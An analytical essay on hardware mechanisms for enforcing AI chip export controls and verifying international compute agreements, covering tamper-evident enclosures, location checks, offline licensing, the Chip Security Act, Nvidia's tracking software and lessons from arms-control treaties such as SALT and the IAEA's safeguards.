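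Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. They emphasise that giving inspectors access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while remote location reporting would probably have to wait for chips that protect their keys better. Petrie and Aarne also think today's trusted execution environments could help with international verification in the interim, especially if supported by tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies.

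### How long better protection would take

The CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years, from January 2024, covers only development by leading chip firms. Ansari reports that CNAS allowed another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, which makes five and a half to eight years in total.

Tamper-evident enclosures could be ready sooner, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne proposed a project to produce one that could be deployed within one to three years. They estimated that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version of a FlexHEG could probably be designed, tested and ready to retrofit to existing chips in less than two years.

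These estimates count from when someone commits to the work, so the passage of time alone does not refute them. A FlexHEG prototype already existed in April 2025, but it measures a chip's power use from outside and does not provide a secure enclosure. A year later, Ansari still classed on-chip compute metering as plausible but without a working prototype.

One obstacle to sealing AI chips in an enclosure is heat. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Another is maintenance. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure around eight chips has a 34% chance of containing at least one failure that year, and an enclosure around a rack of 72 has a more than 97% chance. The operator must either open the enclosure to replace failed chips, which gives a would-be cheat an excuse to get inside,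 or install spares from the start and leave failed chips in place.

Building the protection into new chips would avoid some of these problems but take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before such chips displaced unprotected ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, this would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

A treaty could begin with retrofitted enclosures, because member states would have to present their existing chips for fitting. Under an export control, however, the protection must be in place before the chip is sold, and chips that smugglers already hold will never have it.

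### One device or thousands

The security a chip needs also depends on how many chips an attacker has to break. If finding a method costs F and applying it costs m per chip, breaking n chips costs

F + nm.

Some attackers, such as a spy copying an AI model or a cheat who wants a signing key that many chips share, need only one chip. If each chip has its own key, a thief who extracts one key can fake only that chip's location and has to repeat the work to hide each additional chip.

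An attacker who wants computing power needs thousands of chips, so the average cost per chip matters more than the cost of unlocking the first one. Suppose the research needed to defeat the protection costs $50 million and unlocking each chip costs another $5,000. Unlocking a single chip would then cost just over $50 million, which would deter nearly anyone, but the average cost falls to $11,250 per chip for 8,000 chips and $5,500 for 100,000. If a chip is worth $30,000, the research pays for itself at either scale.

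If an enclosure destroys the chip in half of all attempts, each unlocked chip takes an average of two attempts. Those attempts cost $10,000 in total, and the attacker also loses another chip worth $30,000. The resulting $40,000, before any research costs, is more than the unlocked chip is worth. A response that fails half the time may therefore still be a useful deterrent. These figures are invented, and Petrie and Aarne find the real value of m for the best enclosures very hard to estimate.

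A software flaw is different because m can be close to zero. Once an attacker finds one, it may work on every chip of the same model, however strong the enclosures are. Chips that lose access to essential software when their keys are erased have a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated attacker would need only one copy of that software to get all its chips working again, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

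Larger enclosures are easier to install, but altering the chips inside them takes fewer break-ins. Altering 8,000 chips takes 8,000 successful break-ins if each chip has its own enclosure, but only 112 if each enclosure holds a rack of 72. Treaty partners that want to start quickly would have to accept the weaker protection of larger enclosures or guard the racks more closely.

Petrie and Aarne think that even if older seals are breakable, a state would struggle to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. The seals would add little to that difficulty. Based on mean figures from Los Alamos, one practised person could open and reclose 8,000 of them in about 190 hours, for roughly $5,000. Altering the chips inside would take far more work. A treaty state would have to hide that work from cameras, inspectors and most of its own staff, while a smuggler could do it openly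 on a production line.

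## Export restrictions on buyers who did not agree to them

A firm with 100,000 smuggled chips never agreed to leave them unmodified, and it keeps them where foreign inspectors are not allowed. A seal that shows tampering does not deter this firm, because no inspector will see it broken. The chips can restrict the firm only if they keep enforcing the rule on their own, even when the firm uses whatever laboratories and money it can find to defeat the controls.

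This argument for demanding very secure hardware holds for the firm as described. But smuggled chips usually pass through several businesses, such as server makers, resellers and cloud companies. Some of those have a lot to lose, so a mechanism that is useless against the last holder may still influence an earlier one.

### Location verification

A server checks a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing how long it takes to return the number signed with the chip's secret key. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

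Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier sends a signal, the round trip through fibre can be at most 2,000 km, which puts the chip within 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km, because radio and laser signals travel about 50% faster through air than light does through fibre.

Busy networks and slow processing can only delay a reply, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply is little evidence of where it is.

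This is more useful in places farther from mainland China. The mainland is about 2,200 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 14 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about 1.2 milliseconds to show that it is not on the mainland.

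The test locates the key rather than the chip itself, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. It also requires the chip to respond. A smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet and keep using it, because location verification alone doesn't stop a chip from working.

### Offline licensing

Offline licensing makes the chip stop unless somebody keeps renewing its operating licence. (An export licence, by contrast, is a government's permission to sell the chip abroad.) CNAS and a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the idea in outline. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version that could run on existing chips:

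1. When the chip starts up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it.
2. It searches its memory for an unused operating licence.
3. It checks that the licence is for this particular chip, has a higher number than any licence already used, and carries the regulator's signature.
4. It records the licence number and adds the permitted amount of use to a meter.
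5. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it has another licence.

The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. Petrie's sample licence permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a chip would use that up in just under seven days, so the 29-day training run on 100,000 chips would need five licences per chip, or half a million in all. Software could handle most of this work. Longer licences would save honest owners work but would let a stolen chip run for longer. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more.

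Under this design, inspectors check the data centre where the chips are supposed to be, which they may be able to visit even though they can't visit the smuggler's warehouse. If the chips are missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them, and the chips stop working within about a week wherever they are. To keep using them, the smuggler has to break the lock or keep deceiving the regulator.

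Petrie estimates that a robust version would take about six months to develop, and infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already has the necessary security features. He accepts that physical attacks could defeat it, but hopes they would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license every chip at once, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign.

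Chips already sold would also need an update that their owners have reason to refuse. Petrie would make installing it a condition of favourable treatment on future purchases, or of keeping the warranty. That could persuade a large cloud company but means little to a smuggler, who has no warranty.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

The firmware design has a few critical parts, and an attacker who defeats one of them may unlock the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading the lock across the chip in thousands of small "security blocks". Each block generates its own random number and allows more use only after the regulator signs that number. Each block also performs a small but essential task, such as routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. When the chip loses power, every allowance resets to zero.

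An attacker would have to disable the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If there were 10,000 blocks and an attacker could disable any one of them cleanly 99.9% of the time, the chance of disabling them all without a mistake would be about 1 in 22,000. The main version also stores no secret on the chip, because checking a signature requires only the public key.

Petrie estimates that each block would need under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use under 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The design exists only on paper, and the estimate leaves out the engineering work. The blocks would complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty one could stop a legitimate owner's work. Each renewal would also send about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, which owners of secret systems might not like. New chips take years to design, and replacing the old ones would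 take longer still.

The 1 in 22,000 figure holds only if the attacker has to defeat each block separately. If the blocks share a design, one flaw could let the attacker defeat them all, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip, though a stolen signing key would still unlock every block.

The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend and no state behind it. An attacker spending all of it would pay $100,000 per chip to unlock 10,000 chips, but only $10,000 per chip to unlock 100,000. If a chip costs $30,000, unlocking 100,000 would be worthwhile, so a lock that stops a small smuggling operation may not stop the larger ones that matter most. His more ambitious goal is security against a state that attacks the chips openly, which is closest to what an export ban on a rival power would require.

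### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main American proposal for mandatory chip controls, would require much less than Petrie's designs. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version requires neither location tracking nor a remote off-switch, and that the commerce secretary could waive some of its rules to protect American competitiveness.

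*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the act's March text, which would give Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism may be hardware, firmware or software, but periodic audits at the buyer's site also count. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two in which it could require them, so they might not arrive until four years after the act became law.

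Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, and that a cheat could prepare for scheduled ones. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a similar allegation by American prosecutors, not yet proven in court, that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and the accused used replicas to deceive inspectors. Even a modest hardware check that required each chip to sign a random number would improve on counting boxes, because a replica doesn't have the missing chip's key.

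The March text also requires a report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. That failure is then a reason to question whoever last had the chip.

The signal is useful because large diversions are hard to disguise as breakdowns. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips and 5% fail each year, or about 42 a month. If 1,000 stopped responding in one month, it would be obvious. Ten extra failures a month might look like ordinary bad luck, but at that rate it would take more than eight years to divert 1,000 chips. The seller could make even this slow diversion difficult by asking for every dead chip back.

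The act is close to becoming law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Her sources said that the act and two related bills had changed little. Congress still had to publish and pass the final package, and the White House usually asks for changes at this stage. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would cost the government itself about $12 million by 2031, enough for rules and studies but not for a large staff of inspectors.

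### Nvidia's tracking software

The chip industry initially opposed the act. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

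Nvidia already has a tracking product, however, called Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers to monitor the health, use and location of their chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it also supports attestation on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia's software has used network delays to estimate where chips are operating. This is strong evidence that tracking is feasible when the customer cooperates, but it doesn't show whether tracking would withstand a customer who tries to deceive it.

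Nvidia's monitoring software can observe AI chips but not disable them. When the software was optional, Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, both because of this limit and because operators could decline to install it.

Nvidia has since made refusal harder. In November 2026, it emerged that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all non-American "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use the software so that they could verify their chips for US government audits. Nvidia said that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and that the company would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes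 with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusing.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that no company could stop smuggling alone. "It is too complex", he wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in sharing the responsibility, but it does lack the power to search warehouses or arrest smugglers.

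### H200 sales and China's objections

The United States has also tried selling chips to China under conditions. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and a rule published in January 2026 replaced the earlier presumption that the government would refuse export licences. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, buyers had to screen for compliance, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government also imposed a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China. None of the listed conditions requires a chip to report its location or renew an operating licence.

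The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Chinese government then restricted imports, and in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Its licensed sales to China, which included some related chips, had reached $2.4 billion in the previous quarter.

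Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. When a House committee advanced an export licensing bill in January, the White House adviser David Sacks opposed it on the grounds that it would limit the president's freedom to bargain with China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

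China objects to the controls themselves. Its officials warned in November that further restrictions would disrupt global supply chains, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. After the American rule of 16 November on overseas data centres, the commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported. Beijing has also restricted the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

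Built-in controls also raise security concerns for buyers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals for tracking. Nvidia says that its chips contain no remote off-switch or built-in tracker. An operating licence renewed in Washington would be much closer to what the regulator feared, since the US government could halt a Chinese data centre by not renewing it. Even buyers who intended to obey every rule might then prefer a slower Chinese chip.

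### The leverage an exporter keeps

After a sale, an exporter can still withhold future chips, repairs and software updates from the buyer, and it can prosecute people who helped the buyer evade the controls. The argument for very secure hardware assumes that the exporter has no such leverage. How much these threats matter depends on who has the chips.

The prospect of buying more chips is the strongest incentive for a buyer that wants to keep growing to follow the rules. A Chinese company with 10,000 licensed H200s would have been foolish to break the rules openly and risk losing the next 10,000. Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, such a company may have no future shipments to lose. Beijing had already weakened the threat of a cutoff by turning shipments away, and better Chinese chips would weaken it further.

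Refusing to repair smuggled chips works slowly. If 5% of a smuggler's chips fail each year and can't be replaced, the smuggler still has 81% of them after four years, though by then newer models may have made them less valuable. Withholding updates may achieve even less, because one leaked copy could update every chip.

Prosecution is a serious threat to intermediaries, who often have offices, bank accounts and employees within reach of American or allied courts. The case Exame describes includes the alleged diversion of about $510 million in servers to China within a few weeks. A scheme on that scale needs people to order, repack and ship the equipment, and any of them could inform investigators.

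Congress may pay whistleblowers to report chip smuggling. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, but the bill still needed the House's approval. It would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In the earlier example of 30 conspirators, a reward that raised each person's chance of talking from 2% to 5% would raise the chance of a leak from 45% to 79%.

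An exporter may also learn of smuggling from the AI models trained on the smuggled chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on banned Blackwell chips. If the method is reliable, a developer that publishes its models can't be sure of hiding which chips it used. The evidence is available only after training, though, and doesn't show who supplied the chips or where they are. It could support sanctions against the developer, but it wouldn't help anyone find and disable the chips.

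These forms of leverage mostly affect businesses that want to keep trading. They make smuggling riskier and more expensive, so fewer chips reach an unwilling buyer. Once that buyer has the chips, only a lock on the chips themselves can prevent their use.

### Buyers who accept the conditions

Many of the buyers that matter most to export controls are in third countries, such as cloud companies in Southeast Asia. They may dislike American rules, but they accept a mechanism in exchange for a licence or better supply. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), presented this as a bargain in which better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partners. The RAND paper had a similar purpose, since its subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from the existing controls. Petrie also thought that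 manufacturers might adopt offline licensing if it let them sell to customers they would otherwise have to turn away.

Like a treaty party, such a buyer has agreed to checks and loses something if it fails them. Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and could secretly resell them for $45,000 each, a gain of $150 million. If discovery would cost it $500 million in future business, reselling would lose money on average whenever the chance of detection is above 30%, even if the company keeps the gain.

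An audit could plausibly achieve that, since 10,000 missing chips leave a large gap in a data centre. Signed replies from the chips would guard against replicas. If each chip has its own key, hiding the absence of all 10,000 would require extracting 10,000 keys before the chips left, which would be unattractive even if a state's best laboratory could defeat the hardware.

Now suppose the buyer is a shell company created to obtain one large shipment. It has $20 million to lose and the same $150 million to gain, so even certain detection would not deter it. The exporter has to identify such a company before the sale, or make the chips useless to whoever receives them next. The company's consent to the mechanism gives little assurance, because it never intended to be the real owner.

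Telling the two apart can be difficult. The United States and Singapore have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, for more than a year over suspected chip diversion, which the company denies. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang said in November that Nvidia had counted every one of its chips in Megaspeed's deployments. Such a count shows only where the chips were on the day it was made. In December Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent reports had raised further questions and Nvidia was still investigating.

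The cloud company's consent also doesn't bind anyone who later takes its chips. While the chips are in the agreed data centre, the mechanism mainly has to produce accurate reports, and auditors can check much of what is in those reports. After diversion, the holder is an unwilling buyer whom nobody can inspect. A regulator that wants protection in both situations could combine the two mechanisms by renewing a chip's operating licence only if the chip has recently passed a location check. Diverted chips would soon stop working unless their new holder could break the lock, but an honest customer's chips would also stop if the location service failed for long enough. Longer licences would reduce that risk but let diverted chips run for longer.

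The exporter also can't tell from a chip's location who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, which is why the rule of 16 November covers remote access. Checking compliance requires customer records or attestations about the work run on the chips, and the cloud company may be reluctant to share either.

Even willing buyers are less securely bound than treaty parties. They receive chips in return for their consent, but no promise of restraint from a rival, and they have less reason to comply if they stop needing American chips. Their governments may also refuse to admit American inspectors, but if those governments cooperate, audits can make up for much of the hardware's weakness. The March version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to require the department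 to keep this record, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

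## Agreements that make tampering a breach

Unlike a buyer who accepts export conditions, treaty parties make promises to one another. They can agree in advance that tampering with a monitored chip breaks the treaty, whatever the tampering was for. The case for accepting weaker hardware among them rests on four premises:

1. The party wants the others to believe that it is complying.
2. Tampering leaves evidence that the others will see.
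3. The others can tell deliberate tampering from an accident.
4. Their response costs the party more than it gains by cheating.

The argument holds only if all four premises hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance. The first two premises already fail for the smuggling firm with 100,000 chips, since nobody expects it to comply and nobody can inspect it.

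### Keeping up appearances

Governments sometimes break agreements openly, perhaps to gain leverage in negotiations or to look strong at home. Tamper-evident hardware won't stop a state that does this, but it will alert the other parties promptly.

A state that wants an agreement to last has good reason to hide its own violations. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so its officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade.

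### Seals and cameras as alarms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has decades of experience with tamper-evident equipment. Its inspectors measure a stock of material, then seal the container or point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they usually don't have to measure everything again. They have to investigate any broken seal.

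The agency records the unique marks inside each of its traditional metal seals before use. To check a seal, an inspector removes it and sends it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where a technician compares the marks with the record. Electronic seals pass light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time whenever somebody opens the loop. Cameras inside tamper-indicating housings take pictures at set intervals, and modern ones sign the images digitally so that nobody can replace them undetected. At some points, the agency uses two devices that work in different ways, so that a single failure does not leave a gap in monitoring.

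The agency's deadlines for detection depend on how soon a cheat could benefit, much as Nitze's standard would require. It aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it could be used in a bomb.

Ansari matches several of the agency's methods to equivalents for chips. A chip registry would correspond to the accounts of nuclear material, and power monitoring would correspond to the environmental samples that inspectors take. The analogy is limited because passive detectors at a border can pick up the radiation from nuclear material, but chips give off no such signal.

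Recovering from an alarm is also harder with chips than with plutonium. If a seal on a plutonium container breaks, inspectors can measure the plutonium to learn whether any is missing. They can likewise count the chips in a rack whose seal has broken, but they cannot learn from the count what the chips computed while the seal was broken. The parties would need separate records of that period, such as power readings and network traffic logs, kept outside the broken enclosure.

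A capable state might also tamper without leaving visible traces, since testers at Los Alamos defeated every seal design in two of their studies. The best defence is to surround the seals with other sensors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes monitoring data centres with overlapping video and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. These could detect somebody opening a server but not what its chips were computing, so the state could accept them without exposing its secrets. Inspectors might come often at first. Later they would come only for random checks, changes of equipment and challenge inspections, which another party can demand if it is suspicious.

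Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. They also note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and ask how much it would matter if a flawless system covered only 80% of a state's hardware. In the running example, the other 20% would be 20,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. That gap would be unacceptable under a ban on all training runs of that size, but might be tolerable if the limit were ten times higher.

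### The Biological Weapons Convention

The second premise failed under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme around the time the convention took effect in 1975, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. Western governments learned its scale largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a laboratory in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow to allow visits, which began in 1991 and continued for a few years under a separate arrangement.

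Petrie and Aarne may have had those visits in mind when they credited the convention with impromptu inspections. But the visits resulted from diplomatic pressure after some 15 years of violations, and the visitors never gained access to the main military sites. Petrie and Aarne's broader point, that security need only be strong enough to make cheating not worthwhile, does not depend on this example.

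### Non-interference clauses

Even when the other parties detect tampering with a device, they may be unable to prove what the tampering concealed. Two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, the main products of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), avoided part of this problem. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) (ABM Treaty) restricted defences against missiles, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

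Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side checked the other by "national technical means", such as satellites, radars and electronic listening posts outside the other's territory. Both agreements forbade the parties to interfere with those means or to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. According to the physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, the ABM Treaty set the precedent for expressly accepting this kind of monitoring and protecting it from interference.

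Under these clauses, blinding a satellite would have been a violation even if there was no forbidden missile below it, so the accuser did not have to prove what the satellite would have seen. A compute treaty could protect its seals, cameras and signing keys in the same way. If somebody opened the enclosures of 8,000 chips, the other parties would only have to establish that the openings were unauthorised, even if they never found out what the chips had computed.

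The 1972 wording also allowed for accidents. The ban on concealment covered only deliberate measures. The ban on interference did not contain the word "deliberate", but the ABM Treaty sent questions of unintended interference to a Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that also dealt with ambiguous situations. A party could raise a problem there without accusing the other of cheating.

Routine work was a potential loophole, because neither side had to change its existing construction or overhaul practices to make itself easier to observe. The American delegation was worried enough about covered facilities to issue a separate statement stressing the importance of the clause for submarines being fitted out or berthed. Data centres would have a similar problem, because repairs give staff frequent reasons to open racks. Garwin and Sagdeev note that the ABM Treaty forbade all systems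 except those it specified. A compute treaty could likewise forbid opening an enclosure unless the operator announces it in advance and an inspector watches or a camera records it.

Exceptions based on purpose can undermine such a rule. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, but an agreed interpretation exempted large radars used to track objects in space. In 1983, the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking space objects and did not admit the violation until 1989. If an agreement allowed parties to open enclosures "for research", a party caught tampering could use the same defence.

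### Encrypted telemetry

Missile telemetry shows how much the wording of such clauses matters. Telemetry is the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. Each superpower intercepted the other's signals to learn about the size and performance of new missiles, and encryption could make those signals unreadable.

*SALT II* (1979) allowed encryption except when it "impedes verification". This exception brought back the burden of proof that the non-interference clauses had removed. To prove a breach, the United States would have had to explain which measurements it needed, which could have revealed what its listening posts could intercept. The treaty's ban on shelters over missile silos had a similar qualification, but it is much easier to judge from a photograph whether a shelter impedes verification.

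The United States never ratified SALT II, though both governments said they would respect its limits. President Reagan abandoned it in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, lists encrypted telemetry among the Soviet violations he cited.

Later agreements had clearer rules. START, signed in 1991, required both sides to broadcast test data unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and to exchange recordings, according to a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. New START, which took effect in 2011, applied its rules on test data only to launches selected for a data exchange. For those launches, the annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense prohibited encrypting the data to be shared and taking any measure that denied access to the signal. The launching side also had to announce the frequencies it would use.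 These rules covered fewer flights than START's, but the parties did not have to argue about whether encryption impeded verification.

AI developers have ordinary commercial reasons to encrypt their data, so a compute treaty could not sensibly ban encryption throughout a data centre. It could instead list the reports that each chip must send and require them to arrive on time, signed and in a form that the verifier can read. A missing report would put the state in breach unless the state could show that a fault had caused it.

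### Faults, excuses and agreed investigations

The third premise is hard to satisfy because ordinary faults can look like tampering. Technicians damage seals by accident, cameras lose power, and a software error can corrupt a signed report. The parties can't excuse every such event, because a cheat could then pass off tampering as a fault, but treating them all as cheating would lead to false accusations that soon end the agreement.

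The parties can reduce this problem by measuring the normal rate of faults before the treaty's penalties take effect. Suppose that accidents break an average of two seals a week among 100,000 enclosures. If the accidents are independent, the chance of eight or more broken seals in a week is about 1 in 900. Eight would therefore be a reasonable trigger for an investigation, but not for a punishment, because the chance of reaching that number at least once in a year is about 6% even if nobody cheats.

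Nobody yet knows how often some warning signs appear when no one has broken the rules. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. A treaty that used power readings as an alarm would first need measurements of that error rate.

A second kind of evidence can greatly strengthen a suspicion. Suppose, using invented figures, that the verifier initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating this year. An alarm always sounds when a state cheats, but it also sounds in 20% of honest years, so after an alarm the chance of cheating is still only about 21%. A laboratory test then detects tampering in 90% of real cases and wrongly reports it in 2% of innocent ones. If the test is independent of the alarm, a positive result raises the chance of cheating to about 92%. This is why a treaty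 should specify the second test before anybody needs it.

The parties could agree on a sequence like this:

1. The operator reports the alarm within a day and leaves the equipment where it is.
2. Inspectors from both sides examine it together and compare it with camera and power records.
3. A laboratory that both sides have approved tests the suspect enclosure alongside untouched ones, without knowing which is which.
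4. Inspectors examine a larger random sample from the same site.
5. A joint commission considers the evidence and reports its finding by a fixed deadline.

Refusing any step would itself be a breach, so the other parties would not have to prove what the refusal concealed. This extends the logic of the non-interference clauses. A state that disguised tampering as an accident would need the disguise to hold up at every step, for thousands of chips.

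A verifier might also abuse investigations by raising false alarms to get its experts inside a rival's data centre, so the treaty would need to limit how often they could enter and what they could see. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) reports that the United States carried out 16 in the first 11 months and Russia 17, so visits were routine for both sides.

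No procedure can remove judgement entirely. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says that deciding whether another country has complied is essentially political, because the evidence nearly always leaves some uncertainty. A government may accept a weak excuse because it wants to preserve a treaty, or reject a good one because it wants to leave. An agreed procedure makes either choice harder to justify to allies and the public.

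### Iran's cameras in 2022

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers let the IAEA monitor more than Iran's basic safeguards agreement required, including with cameras where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. From February 2021, Iran kept the cameras running but withheld the recordings from the IAEA.

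On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's board voted 30 to 2 to criticise Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The next day the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced that Iran was removing 27 cameras. The world knew about the removal almost immediately, and Iran did not pretend that it was an accident.

The agency could no longer track Iran's production of centrifuges and their parts. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks it would be unable to reconstruct what had happened. That period passed, and the agency later concluded that it could not restore a continuous record. Even if inspectors returned and counted every centrifuge Iran showed them, they could not be sure Iran had not made others. A compute treaty would face the same problem after a gap in its records.

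The immediate response was weak. Western governments condemned the removal, and talks between Iran and the United States in Doha later that month achieved nothing. When the board passed another critical resolution in November, Iran expanded its enrichment. Iran allowed some cameras back in 2023, but they could not show what had happened in the months without them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and UN sanctions returned that September, but by then the dispute was about much more than the cameras.

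Iran is an imperfect test of the argument because it was no longer trying to look compliant with the 2015 deal. It had already lost much of what the deal offered, so the other parties had less left to withdraw. But it left in place about 40 cameras that its safeguards agreement required. Iran may have had several reasons for keeping those cameras, but its choice is consistent with the idea that a clear legal duty makes a state more reluctant to interfere.

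### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist then at RAND, anticipated this problem in *After Detection—What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Experts at the time were focused on the technical question of how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé objected that detection deters a violator only if it fears what will happen next. The injured government might hesitate to respond because its evidence was disputed, its voters did not want a new arms race or its allies preferred to save the agreement. He did not expect condemnation by world opinion to be much of a substitute for that government's response.

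He already had reason to worry. In March 1935, Germany announced an air force and conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Three months later, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany to build a larger fleet than Versailles permitted. More recently, the Chemical Weapons Convention gave every party the right to request a challenge inspection, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

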